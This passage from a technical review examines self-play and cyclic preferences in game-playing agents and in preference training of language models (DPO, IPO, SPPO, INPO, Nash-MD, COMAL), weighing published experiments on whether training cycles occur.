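| Latest version only | Versions alternate between winning and losing against older ones |
| All past versions, equally often | Most versions beat the earlier ones |
| Most recent half of past versions | Versions beat that half but lose to slightly older ones |
| Past versions, with extra weight on recent ones | A cycle similar to training against the latest version only |
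| Equilibrium mixture of past versions | Versions after the 37th lose to versions 20 to 26 |

Training against the full history worked best by this measure. The result for the recent half suggests forgetting, since the losses begin just outside the range of training opponents. But each table comes from a single training run, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative without reporting how much runs varied.

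*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that a learner playing all past versions equally often may waste many games on much weaker opponents. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead chooses each past version with a probability that depends on how often the learner beats it.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared the methods by relative population performance, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues. It treats all the saved versions from one method as a team, finds the best mixture of members for each of two teams, and scores the margin between the two mixtures. The researchers were surprised that training against only the latest version did as well as the other methods or better. They suggest that the learner quickly cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and that a team can combine these into almost any strategy, so it can be strong even though each of its members is easy to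 exploit.

### Self-play in Blotto and Lotto

The same distinction affects how to read the experiments of Balduzzi and colleagues. One of their games was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, (1, 5, 4) beats (5, 4, 1), which beats (4, 1, 5), which beats (1, 5, 4).

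The other game, Differentiable Lotto, has nine customers at random points on a map. Each player spreads a fixed amount of service over several locations, and customers mostly go to the nearest locations.

In both games, the researchers compared self-play with three methods that keep a population of agents. One trains each new agent against all past agents equally, and another trains it against their equilibrium mixture. The third, rectified Nash response, trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the agents it beats or ties with, because training it against agents it loses to would reduce the population's variety. For example, training Rock to do better against Paper would make it more like Scissors.

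With the same training budget, rectified Nash response did best in both games, the two simpler population methods were about equal, and self-play did worst. But this comparison counted only self-play's final agent, while the other methods could use their whole populations. When the researchers counted all of self-play's past agents, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed the two simpler population methods.

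In noisy rock-paper-scissors, self-play's result depends on whether the learner is scored on its final policy or on a team of its recent versions. A team of Rock, Paper and Scissors beats the final policy by a margin of 0.4, but only ties with a team of the learner's last three versions. Some of self-play's poor result therefore comes from discarding useful agents, though a developer who can deploy only one version would still have to discard them.

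### When skill outweighs the cycle

Blotto gives little reward for general skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that games people enjoy are structured differently. They picture the strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level. The top is narrow at both ends, because few strategies are extremely good and few lose to almost everything, and wide in the middle, where most of the cycling occurs.

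Some of these cycles are provably enormous. In a long game, each strategy can use its early moves to signal which strategy it is. Both players can then follow an agreed list of who should win. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows at least 47 strategies of this kind, and Go allows at least 2^1000. Such strategies sometimes lose on purpose, so a learner that is trying to win may never encounter them.

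Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games. For most of the games, they sampled about 1,000 agents from search programs with different settings, including some set up to lose. They grouped the agents by finding the equilibrium mixture of all of them, removing the agents it used, and repeating this with the rest. The groups were generally largest at middling strength, but in Blotto they kept growing as strength increased.

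They then simulated training with populations of different sizes. Each population started with the weakest agents, and each round replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all nine games, but nearly all populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents. Populations of every size cycled in the disc game, while a single agent was enough to avoid cycling in a game where Elo ratings determined every result.

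In this experiment, a population of one is a cautious form of self-play, since it always chooses the weakest winner. A learner that gains skill faster can make progress even while it cycles. Suppose each policy has a skill level and one of three styles, which beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Each extra level adds 0.02 to the margin, and the winning style adds 0.1. If training can raise skill by only one level per round, the best response is one level higher and uses the winning style.

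| Rounds apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version's win rate | 62% | 44% | 56% | 68% | 50% | 62% | 74% | 56% |

Each version loses to the version from two rounds earlier but beats every version from more than five rounds earlier. Versions three rounds apart have the same style, so the newer one's 56 per cent win rate over the older reflects skill alone. If the policy were cycling without improving, that rate would be 50 per cent.

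Once skill stops rising, the learner cycles among the styles at the top level, with an exploitability of 0.1. This cycle may do little harm if the winning style's advantage shrinks as skill rises, as the spinning-top picture suggests. But the learner reaches the top level only if the stronger policies are also the best responses along the way, and W is not the best response for a learner caught in the loop.

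Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that using search or imitating human players can start a learner above the skill levels where intransitivity is greatest, so it needs fewer kinds of opponents. Developers have still often included older versions of an agent among its training opponents. Hernandez and colleagues report that a team of agents for the video game Dota 2 played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past ones.

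### What newer experiments add

*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) tested self-play on four board games. After training each policy, Savcı trained a fresh opponent against it. The table gives that opponent's win rate in per cent, averaged over eight runs, so a lower rate means the policy is harder to exploit. The anchor is a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy.

| Game | Latest version as opponent | Average past opponent | Average past opponent and anchor |
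|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79 | 86 | 43 |
| Othello | 94 | 86 | 55 |
| Animal Shogi | 25 | 58 | 43 |
| Hex | 93 | 96 | 92 |

Ordinary self-play did best in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess. In a further test, the fresh opponent's win rate fell from 52 per cent after 250 training updates to 28 per cent after 1,000. Self-play also beat the anchored policy directly, by 59 per cent to 40 over 2,048 games. But in Connect Four self-play remained easy to exploit, even though Czarnecki and colleagues had found the spinning-top shape in that game. A strong skill dimension among sampled agents therefore doesn't guarantee that self-play will produce a robust neural network.

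Savcı attributes the poor results in Connect Four and Othello to cycling, because the fresh opponent's win rate stayed high throughout training. But it also stayed high in Hex, and there he blames a learner too weak for the game. A table of results between versions of the policy would help separate these explanations. Leaving draws aside, a perfect opponent would win at least half its games, since it could simply copy the policy, so win rates of 25 and 43 per cent show that the fresh opponents were undertrained.

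*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) provides a full table of win rates for a simulated badminton game, with 200 rallies per pair. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but in parts of the table they do worse than this order would predict. A learner that gains skill while changing style would produce roughly this pattern, though Ding calls the intransitivity only possible.

Ding also compared two ways of choosing opponents over five runs. The learner's ratings levelled off after about 3 million steps when it trained mainly against recent versions, but kept rising until about 5 to 6 million when it switched at that point to a wider range of past versions. The switch also raised the share of hand-written opponents from 5 to 10 per cent, so older versions may not account for the whole gain.

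Wide cycles among the strongest agents would count against the spinning-top account, as would strong agents that often lose to much weaker ones. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system. Their evidence for a narrow top also depends on which agents they sampled. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies, and a sample with many middling agents could make the middle look wider than it is. Their training simulations were limited to the sampled agents, so they couldn't produce a new strategy that beats the strongest ones.

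## Evidence from preference training of language models

Neither of the two main experiments on preference training for language models reports a model that returned to its earlier behaviour. This may not contradict the theory, because the same training methods do cycle in a game with three options. The language-model runs were also short, their updates were incomplete, and the largest experiment used a judge whose preferences cannot form a cycle.

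### How close the main methods come to greedy self-play

Most preference-training methods sample responses from the latest policy, have a judge compare them, and make the winners more likely. The latest policy is therefore the opponent, as in greedy self-play. The methods differ mainly in their reference policy and step size.

- Iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation) fits Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons and raises the probability of high-scoring responses.
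- IPO (identity preference optimisation) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and gives the log-odds between winner and loser a finite target. Its online version keeps a fixed reference, while its iterated version resets the reference every round.
- SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates each response's win rate against the latest policy and raises or lowers its probability accordingly.
- INPO adds a penalty for leaving a fixed reference to the IPO update.
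- Nash-MD also keeps a fixed reference, but its opponent is a blend of the reference and the latest policy.

| Method | Opponent | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-play | Latest policy | None |
| Iterated DPO, iterated IPO, SPPO | Latest policy | Latest policy, reset every round |
| Online IPO, INPO | Latest policy | Starting model throughout |
| Nash-MD | Blend of latest policy and starting model | Starting model throughout |
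| COMAL | Latest policy | Recent version, reset at intervals |

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) explains that iterated IPO with exact updates is the same as multiplicative weights, and that SPPO comes very close to it. The first version of *COMAL* (2024) puts Direct Nash Optimization, another self-play method, in the same family.

Some common settings make these updates close to a full best response, though none is designed to be one. Liu and colleagues trained several models with a step size of η = 500. If one response has a win rate of 0.55 and another 0.45, an exact update with this η multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e⁵⁰, so almost all the probability goes to the response with the highest win rate. With η = 10, their more cautious setting, the factor is only 2.7.

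A neural network doesn't carry out such an update exactly. With η = 500, the IPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of the winner over the loser rise by 250 in each comparison. For two responses of 300 tokens each, that would happen if every token of the winner became about 1.5 times as likely and every token of the loser about two-thirds as likely. One pass over 10,000 prompts at a low learning rate probably achieves only part of that increase. The learner also compares just five sampled responses per prompt. A response with a probability of 1 per cent appears among them about 5 per cent of the time, so the learner will often miss the true best response.

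### An early comparison of opponents

Munos and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects training on a summarisation task. They fine-tuned a small language model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained copies of it for 10,000 steps each against different opponents. A preference model with 3 billion parameters judged the summaries during training, and the much larger PaLM 2 judged the finished models.

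In Nash-MD, the opponent gives each response y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−b) × ρ(y)^b, where π is the current policy, ρ is the starting model and b is the mixing weight. The policy plays against itself when b = 0 and always against the starting model when b = 1. Training with b = 1 therefore aims for a single penalised best response to the starting model, which resembles the first round of greedy self-play, but the researchers didn't run a second round.

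The table shows the percentage of the time PaLM 2 preferred each trained model. The last column is a baseline trained in the usual way with a reward model.

| Mixing weight b | Against starting model | Against self-play | Against reward-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | – | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
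| 0.5 | 98.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 31.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 (starting model only) | 94.3 | 21.1 | 14.8 |

Small mixing weights did best, and the model with a weight of 0.125 beat every other model in the study. But results didn't change smoothly with the weight. The model with a weight of 0.25 did worse against self-play than the models with the next smaller and next larger weights, by more than the 2.3-point margin of error for each comparison. That margin covers only the sampling of summaries, so differences between training runs may be larger than it suggests. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the self-play variants, and they present the experiment as a demonstration of the approach, not as a ranking of methods.

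The model that trained only against the starting model did surprisingly badly. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted, learning to exploit the preference model's judgements of that one opponent. Their discussion reports that it scored 94 per cent against self-play, but according to their tables it scored 94 per cent against the starting model and only 21 per cent against self-play.

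The training scores don't fit the overfitting explanation well. An overfitted model should excel at the objective it trained on, which here was the win rate against the starting model minus the KL penalty. The model trained on that objective scored 0.933 on it by the training judge, while self-play scored 0.981 without training against that opponent. The first model had therefore not found the best response. A likelier cause is the weak training signal that Balduzzi and colleagues describe when a learner already beats its opponent nearly every time.

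The results also do not show that blending the opponent with the reference policy prevented a cycle. In noisy rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, a mixing weight of 0.125 moves the opponent 12.5 per cent closer to the equilibrium, which weakens the outward push of each small step by about 23 per cent. That reduction would not stop a learner that was spiralling outwards quickly.

Munos and colleagues prove that an idealised form of Nash-MD converges. With steps that shrink over time, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. For the experiment's penalty strength of β = 0.008 and T = 10,000, the bound is 12.5, which would still allow the policy to give typical equilibrium responses only about 1/270,000 of the probability the equilibrium gives them. The experiment also used ordinary gradient steps instead of the exact updates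 in the proof.

They also tested an opponent whose parameters were a moving average of the policy's past parameters. PaLM 2 preferred the averaged network to the latest one 66 per cent of the time with the slower of two averages, but only 48 per cent with the faster one. Nash-MD with a mixing weight of up to 0.375 beat both averaged networks.

### The same methods in a three-option game

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in a game where cycling is easy to see. Option b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The only equilibrium is to play a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every method started with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which have an exploitability of 0.14.

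Iterated DPO, iterated IPO and SPPO all cycled and moved away from the equilibrium. According to a calculation for multiplicative weights near the equilibrium, a policy trained with the paper's step size of η = 0.3 circles the equilibrium about once every 100 rounds, and its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 350 rounds.

Iterated DPO moves faster because it uses Bradley-Terry scores. When win rates are close to one half, a response's fitted score is about four times its margin over the current policy, so steps are about four times as large for the same η. One cycle near the equilibrium then takes about 26 rounds. Farther from the equilibrium, Liu and colleagues found that iterated DPO jumps between policies that nearly always choose one option. They suggest that each round settles on one response, the next comparisons favour the response that beats it, and this repeats around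 the cycle. Of the methods they tested, iterated DPO looks most like greedy self-play.

INPO converged, but not to the equilibrium of the original game. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the penalised equilibrium assigns probabilities of about 0.275, 0.280 and 0.445 to a, b and c. Its exploitability is about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the starting policy. The step size of 0.3 was above the limit of 0.196 in the INPO paper's convergence theorem, but within the limit that Nan and colleagues prove for the same update.

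COMAL removes the remaining exploitability by changing the reference policy. It proceeds in stages:

1. Take the current policy as the reference.
2. Use INPO or a similar method to approach the equilibrium of the game with a penalty for leaving that reference.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference and start the next stage.

This works because each completed stage is a multiplicative-weights step that uses win rates against the new policy instead of the current one, which reverses the outward drift. In this game, if the learner solves a stage exactly with a penalty strength of 0.1, a small deviation from the equilibrium shrinks to about 43 per cent of its original length. A multiplicative-weights step of equivalent size (η = 10) that uses win rates against the current policy increases the deviation to about 2.3 times its original length.

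Liu and colleagues ran 200 stages of 25 updates each, and COMAL was the only method they tested that reached the equilibrium. They also prove that the policy converges even when the learner solves each stage only approximately, as long as it makes enough progress.

The main theorem assumes that some equilibrium uses every option that the starting policy uses. This holds in the three-option game but is implausible for a language model, which gives every string of words a nonzero probability, so the equilibrium would have to include nonsense. Liu and colleagues also note that they cannot guarantee that a neural network can solve the stages well enough, and that a single convergence rate for all games is unlikely.

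### COMAL with language models

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a common preference-training dataset. They split the prompts into six parts and trained on one part per round for 18 rounds, making three passes through the full set. COMAL reset its reference after each pass. The table shows COMAL's win rate in per cent against models trained with the other methods.

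| Opponent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Iterated IPO | 60.2 | 56.9 |
| INPO | 64.2 | 57.9 |

In the Llama comparison, the methods differed in more than the reference policy. COMAL used η = 500 for the first six rounds and η = 10 after that, while the other iterated methods kept η constant, so some of COMAL's lead may come from the change in step size. The Qwen comparison better isolates the effect of the reference policy because all the methods used η = 500, and COMAL's lead there is smaller.

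The same judge both trained and evaluated the models. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of a fixed opponent, the results were mixed. With Llama, COMAL led iterated IPO 53.5 to 50.6 per cent on AlpacaEval but trailed it 41.3 to 43.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. With Qwen, it was slightly behind on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues point out that COMAL isn't designed to score highly against one fixed opponent.

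In the reported results, which model ranks higher depends on the opponent. Iterated IPO's Llama model beat the starting model 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent for COMAL's, so a developer who tested only against the starting model would have chosen iterated IPO's. But COMAL's model won when the two were compared directly.

These experiments say little about preference cycles because of the judge. Liu and colleagues averaged the preferences of two Bradley-Terry reward models to imitate disagreement among people. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which response a outscores response b under the two models. The judge prefers a with probability

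½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

This is above 1/2 exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), the condition is d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. So a beats b exactly when the sum of a's two scores is higher than the sum of b's.

The judge therefore ranks all the responses to a prompt by their total score. A single Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the judge's probabilities, as Liu and colleagues note, but the judge's preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so exact greedy self-play on any one prompt would reach an unbeaten response. Cycles become possible with unequal weights or three reward models. A network that can't adjust its response to each prompt separately could also cycle among whole policies, as the three policies over the numbers 1 to 9 do.

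Nevertheless, the Llama models trained with iterated IPO and INPO at η = 500 got much worse in round seven. The judge's preferences between responses contain no cycles, so intransitivity does not explain the decline. Overfitting is one possible cause, since round seven was the first to reuse old prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama's extensive earlier training made it sensitive to further changes, since the Qwen models stayed stable with the same settings.

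In a separate experiment with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, Liu and colleagues used a judge that compares two responses directly and could therefore have cyclic preferences. Training lasted up to 42 rounds. Iterated IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind as its responses grew much longer. INPO got worse after about 30 rounds, which they attribute to convergence, overfitting or both. In the final comparison, COMAL beat iterated IPO 54.5 per cent of the time and the two INPO variants 56.8 and 58.4 per cent of the time.

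### How intransitive the judges are

Munos and colleagues used PaLM 2 to compare all 14 of their models with one another, so their results allow a rough check for cycles in its preferences. Of the 364 possible sets of three models, only two contain a cycle. In one, the reward-model baseline beats self-play, self-play beats one of the averaged networks, and that network beats the baseline. Every win in the two cycles is by 1.2 percentage points or less, well within the margin of error.

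Greedy self-play restricted to these 14 models would settle after two moves. It would move from the starting model to the reward-model baseline, which beats the starting model 99 per cent of the time, and then to Nash-MD with a mixing weight of 0.125. It would stay there because no other model beats that one. The four tables of win rates in *COMAL* also contain no cycles among the models, though the judge used for two of the tables makes cycles less likely.

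Win rates averaged over prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on half the prompts, and all three results are reversed on the other half. The average win rate between any two models is then 50 per cent. Measuring intransitivity on a prompt requires comparing the same three responses repeatedly, because a single set of comparisons often forms a cycle by chance.

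Another approach is to fit a preference model with a separate cyclic part. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each response y both a score r(y) and a vector v(y). The log-odds that y beats z are then

r(y) − r(z) + v(y)ᵀWv(z),

where W is skew-symmetric, so swapping y and z flips the sign. The scores represent an overall ranking and the vectors represent cycles, much as positions do in a sum of disc games.

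Huang and colleagues show why the vectors alone are not enough. With only one disc, no option can beat every member of a cycle, because an option beats only those on one side of the line through it and the centre, while the members of a cycle surround the centre. Adding discs allows such a winner in some games, but for any fixed number of discs there is a cycle that no option can beat in full. A judge for the game with W could therefore fail to represent W as the Condorcet winner, which would be a serious flaw. A separate score solves the problem because W can have a high one.

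On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, the combined model based on Gemma-2B improved on earlier models by 1.23 per cent. It did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers. The small gain is consistent with a ranking explaining most preferences in this test. But it doesn't show how often preferences cycle, because a model can also gain accuracy by handling near-ties better.

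Preferences can have a real cyclic part without making self-play cycle. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the cyclic part adds 0.6 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. A still beats C 80 per cent of the time, while A beats B and B beats C 83 per cent of the time. Starting from C, greedy self-play moves to B, then to A, and stops there. The cyclic part adds one round, but the learner would cycle only if that part exceeded 2, so that C beat A.

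Huang and colleagues also use this separation during training. Their method starts with the ranking and gradually introduces the cyclic part, so that the policy improves in overall quality before it deals with cycles. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, the trained model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. Both results beat those of SPPO with the earlier preference models. The results show that the combination trains good models, but better scores against a fixed opponent are not evidence that the other models were cycling.

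### Would a cycle show up in practice?

Even if a judge has a strong cycle among the best responses to many prompts, whether training follows it depends first on how often the learner returns to each prompt. In Liu and colleagues' 18-round experiments, each prompt came up three times. Greedy self-play needs three rounds to complete even the shortest loop without ties, so a learner that changed its response to a prompt only when training on it could complete at most one loop. Earlier experiments with INPO lasted three rounds, which made one pass over the prompts.

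A general habit could cycle faster because training on one prompt also affects others. For example, a judge might prefer detailed answers to brief ones, cautious answers to detailed ones, and brief answers to cautious ones. The learner could then move around this cycle in every round. With exact multiplicative-weights updates and η = 10, 18 rounds would be enough for even a weak rock-paper-scissors cycle, with a margin of 0.063, to complete a turn near the equilibrium. If the network moves only a small part of the way to its target each round, the same cycle could take hundreds of rounds.

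Random noise in the judge slows the cycle further, without changing its direction, because each update pushes the policy less. If a judge answers at random in 40 per cent of comparisons, a win rate of 0.9 falls to 0.74 and the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24. In rock-paper-scissors, the same noise lowers the penalty strength that full steps need for local stability from 0.231 to 0.139. Systematic errors, however, such as consistently favouring long answers, can create or remove a cycle.

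Many training pipelines also lack the conditions for a preference cycle. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's training resets its reference policy every 400 steps, much as COMAL does. But that training maximises a score for each response instead of a win rate against an opponent. While the scoring rule stays fixed, a preference cycle therefore cannot explain a decline in quality.

Munos and colleagues say that self-play can produce cyclic patterns, but they compare only finished models. Liu and colleagues track each version's average win rate against a fixed group of models, which can miss a cycle. The 42-round experiment with Qwen2-1.5B would be a good place to look for one, since it had many rounds and a judge that could have cyclic preferences. A researcher could tabulate win rates between its saved versions and check whether later responses start to resemble those of much earlier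 versions.
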